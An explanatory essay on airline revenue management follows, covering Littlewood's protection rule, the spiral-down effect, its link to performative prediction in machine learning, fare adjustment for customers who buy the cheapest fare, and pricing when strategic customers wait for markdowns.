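# Strategic customers in yield management, and AI systems trained on behaviour that reacts to them

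## How yield management works and why its data depend on its own prices

Yield management, also known as revenue management, means setting prices and availability over time for a fixed stock that expires. Airlines developed it for the seats on a flight, and hotels, car-rental firms and cruise lines now do much the same. An airline cannot add seats when a flight proves popular, and a seat still empty at departure earns nothing. One more passenger costs the airline very little, so in practice it tries to maximise revenue.

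The airline decides how many seats to sell at low fares by forecasting demand from its past sales. But those sales depended on the fares it offered at the time. Customers bought the cheapest seat they could find or waited for a better price, and the sales records don't show what they would have done at other fares. Machine-learning systems trained on human behaviour have the same problem whenever people adjust to the system, and researchers in that field have developed terms that also apply to airlines.

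### Littlewood's rule

Leisure travellers tend to book early and look for a low fare, while business travellers book late and pay more. An airline that accepted every request could fill the cabin with cheap tickets before business travellers tried to book. Airlines therefore hold back some seats from sale at low fares, and the number held back is called the protection level. An airline turns away full-fare passengers if the level is too low and flies with empty seats if it is too high. McGill and van Ryzin (1999) point out in *Revenue Management* that no fixed percentage works for every flight, because booking habits vary with the season, the day of the week and the itinerary.

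In 1972 Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed a rule for two fares. Suppose x seats remain and somebody asks for one at the low fare. The airline can take that money now. If it refuses, it will sell the last of those x seats at the high fare only if at least x high-fare customers turn up later. So it should hold back the next seat while the chance of selling it at the high fare exceeds the ratio of the low fare to the high fare. In the notation of van Ryzin and Talluri (2005), in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, the airline accepts the cheap request when

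p₂ ≥ p₁ × P(D ≥ x),

where p₂ is the low fare, p₁ the high fare and D the number of high-fare customers still to come.

Suppose an airline sells a 100-seat flight at two fares, 200 and 140 dollars, a ratio of 0.7. High-fare demand averages 75 and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counting independent arrivals. The chance that at least 70 high-fare customers appear is about 73 per cent, so the 70th seat reserved for them is worth about 147 dollars on average, more than the certain 140 from a low-fare sale. For the 71st seat, the chance drops to about 69 per cent and the expected value to about 139 dollars, so the airline does better to sell that seat at the low fare. It therefore protects 70 seats and offers 30 at the low fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) uses the same fare ratio and forecast and also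 gets 70. This level is a little below average demand because the low fare is fairly close to the high one. If the low fare were much lower, the airline would protect more than 75 seats.

The calculation assumes that all cheap-fare customers arrive before any higher-fare customers. Van Ryzin and Talluri defend this as a reasonable approximation and also as the hard case, because the airline could simply serve people in order if the higher-fare customers came first. The calculation also assumes that demand for one fare is statistically independent of demand for the other, and that demand for each fare does not depend on which fares are open. This last assumption would hold only if ticket restrictions kept every customer in the intended fare class, and van Ryzin and Talluri concede that in practice they do not.

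Littlewood was solving a problem that BOAC had created by offering "earlybird" fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead. American Airlines followed with its Super Saver fares in 1977, shortly before the deregulation of US airlines, and began using a full computerised system in January 1985. It could then match the fares of its low-cost rival PeopleExpress while limiting the number of cheap seats on each departure. PeopleExpress went from a profit of 60 million dollars in 1984 to a loss of more than 160 million by 1986. Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow reported in *Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992) that, by the airline's estimate, the practice had brought in 1.4 billion dollars over three years.

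### Who sets a fare

A modern airline splits yield management between separate departments. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) uses the internal data and pricing code of a large US airline, covering nearly 300,000 flights on 470 routes. A pricing department sets the menu of possible fares and their restrictions, such as a requirement to book 14 days ahead. A revenue management department forecasts demand. A program then uses the menu, the forecast and the remaining capacity to allocate a number of seats to each fare. The traveller sees the cheapest fare that still has seats, a price that nobody at the airline picks directly.

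The program is closer to Littlewood's two-fare problem than one might expect. It compares today's demand with the sum of all later demand, without accounting for the fact that it will run again tomorrow. It also ignores competitors' fares and the airline's own other flights. Its code has hardly changed in 25 years. The demand forecasts that go into it are used partly to predict sales and partly to push up the price. Analysts knew that the program tended to price too low, so they scaled their demand estimates up, and the forecasts exceeded actual bookings by 15 per cent on average.

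### Why sales are not demand

Booking records understate demand. Once an airline closes a fare, it stops recording bookings at that fare, and the customers it turns away may not appear in the data at all. Airlines have long used statistical corrections for this, which they call unconstraining.

Customers who move between fares are harder to deal with. In an example from van Ryzin and Talluri, an airline can sell tickets at 800, 500 and 450 dollars. The cheapest requires a Saturday-night stay and three weeks' notice, the middle one only the notice, and the dearest neither. When the airline offers the 800- and 450-dollar tickets, 30 per cent of arriving customers buy at 800. When it adds the 500-dollar ticket, only 10 per cent do. The rest of that group can book three weeks ahead but will not stay over Saturday, and they switch to the middle fare as soon as it exists. (For this reason the best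 menu can contain the highest and the lowest fare without the one between.)

The demand for 800-dollar tickets has no single value. More generally, Kleywegt and colleagues point out that the quantity a revenue manager records as high-fare demand has a different probability distribution for each protection level. Unconstraining can add back a customer whom the airline refused, but it does not identify the customer who would have paid 800 dollars but was recorded as a buyer at 500. If the airline keeps forecasting from such records, its protection levels and revenue can fall flight after flight, a process known as spiral-down.

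### Three ways to react to a pricing rule

Customers can switch to the cheapest ticket without foresight, just by comparing the fares on offer. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, 91 per cent of buyers took the lowest available fare. A myopic customer, who buys now if today's price is below what the product is worth to them, without thinking about later prices, could do this too.

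A seller can adjust Littlewood's rule for this behaviour if it knows what fraction of low-fare customers would pay the high fare on finding the low one closed. If one in five would, refusing a low-fare request costs the airline less, and in the earlier example it should protect 72 seats instead of 70. If more than 70 per cent would, it should never open the low fare, since a 70 per cent chance of 200 dollars is already worth the 140 dollars that fare brings in. The airline needs a figure for this fraction, and van Ryzin and Talluri report that the figures in use are often made up.

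A strategic customer compares buying now with what they expect from waiting and picks the better option. To do this, they need some belief about what the seller will charge next week, and forecasting tools can help them form it. Levin and McGill, writing for the operations-research society INFORMS in *Revenue Management in the Era of Social Networking* (2010), describe Farecast, a website that predicted whether an airfare would rise or fall over the coming week and claimed to be right 70 to 75 per cent of the time.

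Customers can also hide information that the seller uses to set prices. If a shop charges more to people who browse from a wealthy district, a resident can browse from somewhere else. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) studies buyers who manipulate the features the seller observes while their true features stay the same. These buyers have to know or guess which facts about them raise the price today, but they don't need to forecast future prices.

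Most pricing models assume myopic customers, because modelling strategic ones turns the seller's calculation into a game that is often intractable. This shortcut is defensible. If price-sensitive shoppers habitually wait for the clearance sale, past data will show high price sensitivity at the end of the season, and a model fitted to those data will predict it correctly without any theory of why. Van Ryzin and Talluri accept this defence as long as new prices stay close to old ones. But they warn that the model will recommend another clearance sale because that is when customers respond to price, even though they may respond then only because years of sales have taught them to wait. A constant price that customers believed in might earn more, but the seller would never discover this from the data.

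### Retraining, stability and optimality

Fifteen years after that warning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) introduced terms for the problem in machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their central device is the distribution map, a function that gives the data that would result from deploying each model a firm could choose. Retraining means fitting a model again on data produced while the previous version was in use, then deploying the new one. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the data it produces. This can be tested by checking whether another model would do better on the present data, held fixed. A model is performatively optimal if no other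 model would do better when each is scored on the data its own deployment would produce.

Suppose a seller has one product, a ticket, and may charge at most 200 dollars for it. At a price of p dollars it sells 100 − p/2 tickets on average, but it does not know this relation. Each time it retrains, it assumes that the latest number of buyers would have been the same at any price, and it looks for a price that would have earned more from them. With 50 buyers, each dollar added to the price appears to bring in another 50 dollars, so a higher price always looks better. The seller moves cautiously, starting at 100 dollars and raising the price after each round by one dollar for each ticket sold in that round.

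| Price (dollars) | Average tickets sold | Revenue (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 150 | 25 | 3,750 |
| 175 | 12.5 | 2,188 |
| 187.50 | 6.25 | 1,172 |
| approaching 200 | approaching 0 | approaching 0 |

At 200 dollars nobody buys, so the data contain no buyers from whom another price would have earned more. Retraining therefore leaves the price unchanged, which makes 200 dollars the performatively stable price. The performatively optimal price is 100 dollars, where the seller began. A seller who moved straight to the best price according to the latest data would have gone from 100 to 200 dollars in one step.

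The example is a one-product version of a standard test problem. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) uses a version with several goods, and there too gradual retraining settles at prices that earn less than the optimum. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same linear fall in demand. No real airline prices this crudely, but one that treats high-fare demand as fixed while its own protection level changes that demand makes a milder form of the same mistake. Kleywegt and colleagues' distribution of recorded demand for each protection level was in effect a distribution map, sixteen years before the term appeared.

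The table shows why the seller does not return to a lower price. At 150 dollars it has 25 buyers and earns 3,750. Based on those data, the seller expects a cut to 100 dollars to bring in only 2,500, so it rejects the cut. But the cut would attract 25 more buyers and bring in 5,000. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish learning, which means doing well on present data, from steering, which means shifting the data in a more favourable direction. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing the seller observes there contradicts its choice. The shop with its yearly clearance sale may be in the same position.

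The three customer reactions do not fit the vocabulary of performative prediction equally well. Choosing the cheapest fare fits it directly, but whether hiding information fits is disputed. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* distinguishes its problem from performative prediction on the ground that features in the latter genuinely change, while Perdomo and colleagues count every kind of strategic adaptation they know of as a special case of performative prediction. The broader reading seems consistent with the definition, because a distribution map describes the recorded data, whether true or false. The difference between real and feigned changes still matters to the seller's revenue, since a buyer who only looks poorer would have paid the higher price.

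The basic framework of performative prediction assumes that data depend only on the model currently deployed, so the same model deployed on two dates must produce the same data. Customers who wait for lower fares fit this assumption poorly, because they act on expectations that they may have formed under an earlier policy. If an airline has cut fares at the last minute for years and then stops, some customers will probably keep waiting, and its first months of sales would be a poor guide to what the new policy will eventually earn. Customers may also react to a price that the seller does not charge. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, consider an airline that shows one price on comparison sites and sets another on its own booking page.

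## A forecast that lowers the demand it measures

Some people in the airline business knew about spiral-down before anyone had a theory of it. Kleywegt and colleagues set out the mathematics in a 2004 conference paper and published the full version in 2006. Their model covers a single repeated flight, such as the 8 am Monday departure from New York to Los Angeles, with two fares and three kinds of customer. Some customers buy only high-fare tickets, and some buy only low-fare ones. The rest are flexible and would pay either fare, but they buy the low one while it is on sale.

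The flexible customers foresee nothing. They don't know that the airline protects seats, and they don't wait for a better price.

Suppose the airline protects fewer seats than it did last week. The low fare stays open longer, more flexible customers buy at that fare, and high-fare sales fall. The airline interprets this as a drop in high-fare demand and cuts its forecast. Littlewood's rule then gives a lower protection level for next Monday, and the low fare stays open even longer.

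### The update rule

Write Lₖ₋₁ for the protection level on flight k, and Xₖ for the high-fare demand that the airline records on that flight. What it records depends on the level it chose:

P(Xₖ ≤ x) = G(Lₖ₋₁, x).

After the flight, the airline combines all its records so far into Ĥₖ, an estimate of the distribution of high-fare demand. It then sets the next level at a quantile of that estimate:

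Lₖ = Ĥₖ⁻¹(γ), where γ = 1 − p₂/p₁.

This is Littlewood's rule in another form. With a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7, γ is 0.3, so the airline looks for the number of seats that high-fare demand would exceed on about 70 per cent of flights.

Ĥ wrongly omits G's dependence on the protection level. The airline thinks it is sampling repeatedly from one distribution of demand, but each change in the protection level changes that distribution.

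### A flight with 100 seats

In Kleywegt and colleagues' example, the plane has 100 seats and the fares are 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who buy only the low fare arrive first, followed by 50 flexible customers and then 50 who buy only the high fare. The airline believes there are only two groups, 75 low-fare customers followed by 75 high-fare ones, so it protects 70 seats for the high fare, as in the earlier illustration of Littlewood's rule.

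The best level is 95. If the airline closes the low fare early, the flexible customers also pay the high fare, so there are 100 high-fare customers on average, and Littlewood's rule gives a level of 95 for that demand. Expected revenue is then about 96 times the high fare, against 91 at a level of 70. An airline that worked out its level once and never looked at its sales again would lose about 6 per cent.

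The airline does much worse when it learns the protection level from sales. Kleywegt and colleagues started the level at 100 and updated it by stochastic approximation, a standard method that moves an estimate by a small step after each observation. In ten simulated runs, the level spiralled down towards zero, its worst possible value. With no seats protected, the airline sells nearly every seat at 0.7 and earns about 71, a quarter less than it could.

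The protection level would hold steady only if recorded high-fare demand exceeded it on 70 per cent of flights. But the airline in this example records only tickets sold. Once early customers have bought all the unprotected seats, only the protected seats are left, so high-fare sales can't exceed the protection level. The airline therefore keeps concluding that it protected too many seats.

### Counting the customers who were turned away

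In this example, complete records would stop the spiral. If the airline could count everyone who asked for a high-fare ticket, including those who came after the plane was full, it would record about 100 of them at any level above 50 or so, and Littlewood's rule would take it back to 95. This is the case for unconstraining, the statistical correction for lost sales. Shops need it too. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), a paper on inventory, simulates a shop that forecasts demand from its sales and ignores the days when it ran out. Each stockout lowers the forecast, the shop orders less, and it runs out again. (The paper concedes that any real inventory manager would step in before things got that bad.)

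On other flights, complete records don't help. In *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a student thesis on the 2006 article, Eijken (2009) gives an example that can be checked by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and exactly 50 customers want to fly. All of them would pay 400 for a ticket but prefer to pay 100. The airline sees every customer and starts with the best possible policy, protecting all 60 seats. After each flight, it sets the protection level at the 75 per cent quantile of everything it has recorded.

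| Flights | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| from 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

On the first flight, the airline protects 60 seats and records a high-fare demand of 50, so it lowers the protection level to 50. Ten of the 50 customers then buy the seats released at the low fare, and the airline records a high-fare demand of 40. Until high-fare sales reach zero, recorded demand is always ten below the protection level, because ten seats always fly empty. A longer history slows the fall but doesn't stop it, because the older, higher records lose their weight gradually. From the third stage on, each stage lasts four times as long as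 the one before.

The same mistake can do serious harm on one flight and none on another, depending on how many customers there are for the seats. With 60 customers for the 60 seats, recorded demand would equal whatever protection level the airline started with, so the level would not change. With more than 60, if the records were complete, the level would rise until the airline protected every seat, which is the right policy for these customers.

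Eijken also restates the general results of the 2006 article. Suppose that recorded high-fare demand is on average equal to the current protection level, and that the airline assumes a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. Then the expected level after flight k is

Lₖ₋₁ + β/k, where β = σΦ⁻¹(γ)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the low fare is more than half the high fare, γ is below one half and β is negative. The steps get smaller with each flight, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the level eventually falls below any number and the airline protects nothing. If the low fare is less than half the high fare, the level climbs instead. Under an exponential distribution the dividing line is a ratio of 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Neither threshold depends on how many people want to fly.

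The speed of the fall varies greatly with the forecasting method. In Kleywegt and colleagues' simulation, the fall took many hundreds of flights, or more than a decade of Monday departures. In Eijken's simulation of a flight with 100 seats, about 100 customers and complete records, the method based on the normal distribution cost the airline 7 per cent of its revenue in fewer than five flights.

### Why a good forecast doesn't help

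Kleywegt and colleagues assume throughout that the airline forecasts well, meaning that if the distribution of recorded demand settles down, the airline's estimate approaches that distribution. Such an airline will eventually forecast its high-fare sales correctly for the protection level it is using. To choose a better level, it would need to know what its sales would be at other levels.

The process can come to rest at any level L that satisfies

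L = G(L, ·)⁻¹(γ),

which is to say, any level that produces the records that justify it. Zero is one in Eijken's example. The airline expects no high-fare customers, offers everybody the low fare, and duly records no high-fare customers. In the terms of the previous section this policy is performatively stable, and it is also the least profitable one available. The performatively optimal policy was the one the airline used on its first flight. Forecast accuracy would not reveal the problem: on the second flight the airline expects 50 high-fare customers, gets 40 and earns 17,000, while on flight 1,025 its forecast is exactly right and it earns 5,000.

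A more accurate forecast can reduce revenue. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) simulates flights where demand differs from the forecast. It uses EMSRb, a common extension of Littlewood's rule to more than two fares. Correcting the forecast lowered revenue when demand was higher than expected. With a version of EMSRb that accounts for customers switching between fares, correcting the forecast raised revenue whether demand was higher or lower than expected.

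Researchers still publish rules that treat demand as fixed. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) calculates how many premium seats an airline should protect rather than release to economy passengers. Its formula assumes that releasing seats doesn't change the forecast of premium demand. That is reasonable if premium customers never buy economy in the hope of an upgrade. If some do, an airline that keeps updating the forecast from its own premium sales could start the same spiral.

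### Modelling the choice between fares

The direct fix is to stop forecasting demand for each fare separately. *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior* (Talluri and van Ryzin, working paper 2001, journal article 2004) models how customers choose from the whole set of fares on offer. For each possible set, the model gives the probability that an arriving customer buys each ticket in it, or buys nothing. The airline then decides which set to offer, given the seats and time it has left.

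The earlier example with tickets at 800, 500 and 450 dollars comes from this paper. When the airline offers only the 800- and 450-dollar tickets, 80 of every 100 arriving customers buy one, and they pay a total of 46,500 dollars. If the airline adds the 500-dollar ticket, all 100 buy and they pay 50,500. The 20 extra passengers add only 4,000 dollars, or 200 each, because some customers who would have paid 800 now pay 500. The airline should open the 500-dollar fare only if it expects to get less than 200 dollars for a seat by holding on to it.

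Fiig, Isler and colleagues (2010), in *Optimization of mixed fare structures*, turn this calculation into a method called fare adjustment. They replace each fare with the revenue that opening it adds per extra passenger:

adjusted fare = (TRₖ − TRₖ₋₁) / (Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁),

where TRₖ is total revenue and Qₖ the number of passengers when fare k is the lowest one open. In their example, an airline sells identical tickets at six prices, so everyone buys at the lowest open price. Leaving aside the size of the plane, the figures are:

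| Lowest open fare (dollars) | Passengers | Total revenue (dollars) | Adjusted fare (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 31.2 | 37,486 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 42.1 | 42,167 | 428 |
| 800 | 56.9 | 45,536 | 228 |
| 600 | 76.8 | 46,100 | 28 |
| 400 | 103.7 | 41,486 | −172 |
| 200 | 140.0 | 28,000 | −372 |

Traditional systems would open the 400-dollar fare, which would bring in about 27 more passengers, but the 77 who were paying 600 dollars would each pay 200 less. The airline should keep that fare closed, even though a 100-seat plane would then leave with 23 empty seats.

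Fare adjustment appeals to airlines because they can enter the adjusted fares into their old software, which processes them as if demand for each fare were independent. Most real fare structures serve both customers who care about a ticket's conditions and customers who only want the lowest price. Boyd and Kallesen (2004), in *The science of revenue management when passengers purchase the lowest available fare*, proposed separating the two groups. An airline can forecast demand from the first group using past bookings, but for the second it has to estimate how many people would buy at each price.

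### The data that the repair needs

That estimate is hard to make because an airline learns whether people will pay a higher fare only when the lower one is closed, as Belobaba told his MIT students in *Airline Revenue Management* (2008). An airline that has already spiralled down keeps its cheap fares open nearly all the time, so it has very little of the data it needs to recover. Some airlines have closed a cheap fare at random to see what customers do. They lose some sales, but the resulting records don't simply reflect the current policy.

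Airlines also can't see the people who look at the fares and leave. If an hour passes without a booking, nobody may have looked, or somebody may have looked and found the price too high. Talluri and van Ryzin handle this with a method called expectation-maximisation. The airline starts by guessing how often customers arrive and how much they mind paying more. It uses these guesses to calculate, for each hour without a sale, the probability that a customer looked and left. It then refits the model, treating those probabilities as observations, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

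The method has a limit that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Suppose an airline sells one ticket at one price and makes a sale in 20 per cent of periods. A customer might arrive in 40 per cent of periods and half of them buy, or one might arrive in 80 per cent and a quarter buy. The sales records would look the same, but the two explanations imply different effects from a price change. Talluri and van Ryzin acknowledge that when several models fit the purchases equally well, the airline can't tell from its data which one is right.

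Small errors in these estimates matter. Eijken tried correcting the protection rule for the fraction of low-fare customers who would pay the high fare if they had to. The true fraction in the simulation was about two-thirds. When the rule assumed a half, the protection level still spiralled down, and when it assumed 60 per cent, the level fell more slowly. At 70 per cent, not every forecasting method made the level fall, and one made it rise. But at that fare ratio, the corrected rule stops selling low-fare tickets once the assumed fraction reaches 70 per cent, so this result is poor evidence that the forecasts worked.

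The choice model itself may also be wrong. In the multinomial logit, a standard choice model, each ticket has a weight based on its price and conditions, and the probability that a customer chooses it is proportional to that weight. In *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, Cao, Kleywegt and Wang found from airline bookings that customers pick the cheapest open fare far more often than such a model predicts. Their version gives that fare extra weight.

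### How much revenue is at stake

Estimates of the loss come from simulations and vary widely. In *Pricing Challenges*, Belobaba (2006) simulated two competing airlines that used traditional seat control, and found that revenue fell by up to 45 per cent when he removed the restrictions on their cheap tickets. This overstates the effect of spiral-down, because an airline that can't keep business travellers out of cheap seats would earn less even with perfect forecasts. His comparison of traditional seat control with selling seats to whoever came first is more informative. Seat control earned between 7 and 12 per cent more while some restrictions or advance-purchase rules remained, but only 0.1 per cent more once all of them had gone, so the forecasting and optimisation then added almost nothing to revenue.

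Fiig and colleagues simulated how much revenue an airline could recover when it sold tickets without restrictions and had no competitors. Separate forecasts for price-minded customers raised its revenue by 16 per cent, and fare adjustment brought the total gain to 35 per cent, although the share of seats filled fell from 85 to 74 per cent. Against a competitor that kept the old methods, the total gain was 20 per cent. The competitor's revenue also rose, by 14 per cent, because it picked up the low-fare passengers the first airline turned away.

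In a network where only some routes had unrestricted fares, the gain was much smaller. Belobaba put it at 3 to 4 per cent in 2008, including the benefit of managing connecting flights together. I expect most airlines of the time were closer to this figure, since few sold tickets with no restrictions at all.

In Talluri and van Ryzin's simulation of a plane with 185 seats and ten fares, their method earned 12 per cent more than a traditional one that already had a rough correction for switching. The gain disappeared when they made the customers more sensitive to price, because people who found the cheap fares closed mostly left without buying. The test also favoured their method, since the simulated customers followed exactly the type of choice model that the airline was fitting.

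All these customers choose only among the fares open when they arrive. Talluri and van Ryzin state that their model leaves out buyers who respond to the seller's policy or to their own past purchases. A traveller who finds the cheap fare closed can pay more or give up the trip, but can't come back next week to see whether the fare has reopened.

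## Customers who wait: the equilibrium and how they learn to reach it

Real travellers can come back next week, and many know that the price may be lower by then. Spiral-down came from misread records, but when customers wait, a seller can lose revenue even if it knows exactly how many people would buy at every price, because the customers know that it will want to cut the price later.

Most commercial pricing software assumes that customers are myopic, meaning that they don't wait for a lower price. Liu and van Ryzin (2008), in *Strategic Capacity Rationing to Induce Early Purchases*, consider this assumption reasonable for food and impulse purchases. It is harder to defend for a plane ticket that a customer could buy at any time in the next three months.

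### Two periods and one hundred customers

Suppose a seller has two periods in which to sell a product that then expires. The seller has enough for everyone, and serving one more customer costs nothing. One hundred customers value the product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, so at a price of p dollars, 100 − p of them would be willing to buy. (Fractions of a customer below are averages.) Both sides discount the second period by a factor of 0.8, so a dollar of revenue or of benefit to a customer counts for 80 cents if it comes in that period.

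Myopic customers buy in the first period if the first price, p₁, is below their value. The customers who remain have values between 0 and p₁, and the seller earns most from them by charging half of p₁. Its total revenue is

p₁(100 − p₁) + 0.8 × (p₁/2)² = 100p₁ − 0.8p₁²,

which is highest when p₁ is 62.50 dollars. The seller gets that price from 37.5 customers, then cuts it to 31.25 and sells to another 31.25. It earns 3,125 dollars.

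A strategic customer with value v compares v − p₁, the gain from buying now, with 0.8(v − p₂), the gain from waiting for the second price, p₂. The two gains are equal at the cutoff

v* = (p₁ − 0.8p₂) / 0.2.

Customers with values above the cutoff buy now, because a delay costs them more than the lower price saves them. Those below it wait.

If customers expect a price of 62.50 dollars followed by 31.25, the cutoff for buying early is 187.50 dollars. Nobody values the product that highly, so everybody waits. But a seller that still has all 100 customers will charge 50 dollars, not the 31.25 they expected. They would all have waited even if they had expected 50, because the customer who values the product most, at 100 dollars, gains 37.50 by buying early and 0.8 × 50 = 40 by waiting. Fifty customers then buy at 50 dollars, and the seller earns 2,000 dollars after discounting.

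That outcome is a rational expectations equilibrium for a first price of 62.50, meaning that customers' beliefs about the future price match the price the seller then finds it best to set. The seller could have chosen a better first price. If customers with values above v* buy early, the rest have values from 0 to v*, and the best second price is v*/2. Putting this into the cutoff formula gives p₁ = 0.6v*, and the seller's revenue becomes

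0.6v*(100 − v*) + 0.8 × (v*/2)² = 60v* − 0.4v*².

This is highest at a cutoff of 75. The seller charges 45 dollars and then 37.50. A customer with a value of 75 gains 30 dollars whether they buy at the first price or wait for the second.

| Customers | Seller | First price | Second price | Early sales | Late sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Expects them to be myopic | 62.50 | 31.25 | 37.5 | 31.25 | 3,125 |
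| Strategic | Expects them to be myopic | 62.50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Strategic | Expects them to wait | 45 | 37.50 | 25 | 37.5 | 2,250 |
| Strategic | Is bound to a constant price | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |

A seller that understands its customers recovers only 250 of the 1,125 dollars it lost when they became strategic. It gains another 250 if it can commit to a price of 50 in both periods. Nobody then has a reason to wait, and half the customers buy immediately.

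### Why a constant price is best and hard to keep

A seller that promises a constant price has an incentive to break the promise. Once 50 customers have bought at 50 dollars, the other 50 have values between 0 and 50, and cutting the price to 25 would bring in another 500 dollars after discounting. If customers believed the promise, the seller would earn 3,000 dollars in total by breaking it. But if customers expect the cut, only those with values above 83 dollars buy at 50, the seller later cuts the price to about 42, and it earns 2,222 dollars, which is less than it would earn by openly planning a sale.

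Ronald Coase described this problem in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), where he imagined that one person owned all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell some of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. After the first sales, however, the owner could gain by repeatedly lowering the price a little to sell more land. Buyers who foresee this won't pay the high price. Coase concluded that the owner would have to sell at roughly the competitive price from the start, a claim now known as the Coase conjecture.

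The faster a seller can adjust its prices, the less it can charge, and the example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the product never expires and the seller can cut its price in every period for ever. With the same discount of 0.8 per period, it would open at about 31 dollars and earn 1,545. If it could change the price so often that waiting for the next change meant a loss of only 1 per cent, it would open at about 9 dollars and earn 455.

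An airline is in a better position than Coase's landowner because its flight leaves on a fixed date. Even if customers lost nothing by waiting, they could wait only until the last period, when the seller would charge 50 dollars and earn 2,500. With only two periods, a seller that cannot commit to future prices loses at most about 11 per cent of revenue at any discount rate, if it sets the best prices it can.

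Nancy Stokey studied a seller that can commit to its future prices in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination* (1979). She found that if buyers and seller discount the future at the same rate, the seller does best not to lower its price over time. In the two-period example, the seller's revenue from any pair of prices that it announces and keeps is

0.2 × v*(100 − v*) + 0.8 × p₂(100 − p₂).

The sum is a weighted average of the revenues from two constant prices, v* and p₂, so a planned markdown can't earn more than the better of the two. Each half of the sum is highest when its price is 50. If the seller were more patient than its customers, revenue would no longer be this weighted average, and a planned markdown could earn more than any constant price.

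A seller that commits to future prices needs a way to convince customers, such as a price guarantee. Commitment can also change how many customers think ahead. *Becoming Strategic* (Aflaki, Feldman and Swinney, 2020) models customers who choose whether to be strategic. It finds that fixing future prices can make it easier to think ahead, encourage more people to wait and leave the seller with less profit than flexible prices would.

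### When the product can run out

So far, a customer who waits is sure to get the product. On a busy flight, the seats may be gone. If q is the chance that the product is still available in the second period, waiting is worth 0.8q(v − p₂), and the cutoff becomes

v* = (p₁ − 0.8q × p₂) / (1 − 0.8q).

*Behavioral Anomalies in Consumer Wait-or-Buy Decisions and Their Implications for Markdown Management* (Baucells, Osadchiy and Ovchinnikov, 2014) gives this formula as the standard one in research on markdowns. At fixed prices of 62.50 and 31.25, the keenest customers buy early only if q is below about 68 per cent. If q is 50 per cent, the cutoff is 83 and about 17 customers buy early.

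A customer's chance of finding a seat depends on how many others wait, so in equilibrium customers must predict each other as well as the seller. Suppose the seller has 40 seats and keeps to those two prices. If customers with values above 72.50 buy early, they take 27.5 seats, and the remaining 12.5 go to the 41.25 people who want one at the lower price. Each of those people has a 30 per cent chance of a seat, which gives a cutoff of 72.50, the same as the one assumed. The seller earns 2,031 dollars, but would earn 2,400 by charging everyone 60, the price at which exactly 40 customers want to buy.

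Gallego, Phillips and Şahin proved a more general version of this comparison in *Strategic Management of Distressed Inventory*. If all customers are strategic and risk-neutral, and the seller knows total demand and how much people are willing to pay, no markdown policy beats the best single price. Their proof uses the same weighted average as above, with the chance of availability in place of the discount. The result still holds if the product loses a fixed amount of its value to every customer by the second period, as a winter coat might.

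Sellers rarely know demand in advance, and this uncertainty can make a markdown worthwhile. In one of Gallego and colleagues' examples, a shop has 60 units of a new item and 250 potential customers. There is a 70 per cent chance that the item is a hit, in which case customers would pay an average of 70 dollars. Otherwise they would pay an average of 50. The best single price is about 100 dollars, which sells out a hit but leaves stock unsold if the item does badly. The shop can instead announce that it will charge 91 dollars first, then 71 if any stock remains. A hit sells out at 91, because customers know they have only a 30 per cent chance of seeing the lower price. If the item does badly, the shop clears its stock at 71. It earns 5,480 dollars on average, compared with 5,212 from the single price.

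Whether customers wait also depends on how many rivals they expect. *Dynamic Pricing of an Expiring Item under Strategic Buyers with Stochastic Arrival* (Choi, Kwon and Min, 2025) models the sale of a single event ticket to buyers who arrive at random and can see the whole schedule of future prices. If few buyers are likely to come, each can safely wait for the lowest price, and the seller does best to keep the price constant. If many are likely to come, anyone who waits will probably lose the ticket to someone else, so buyers purchase as soon as the price drops below what the ticket is worth to them, as myopic customers would. A seller in a hurry then does best to lower the price steadily.

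Customers who wait can help the seller. Suppose a theatre has two seats left and always sells leftovers for 40 dollars just before the show. A customer who values a seat at 100 dollars would wait if nobody else were interested. But if three other people are waiting for the 40-dollar seats, the chance of getting one is a half. Waiting is then worth 30 dollars, so the customer will pay up to 70 to be sure of a seat. *Intertemporal Pricing With Strategic Customer Behavior* (Su, 2007) found this effect in a model where customers arrive throughout the season and differ in what they would pay and how patient they are. Low-value customers who wait compete with high-value ones for the remaining stock, which makes the high-value customers willing to pay more.

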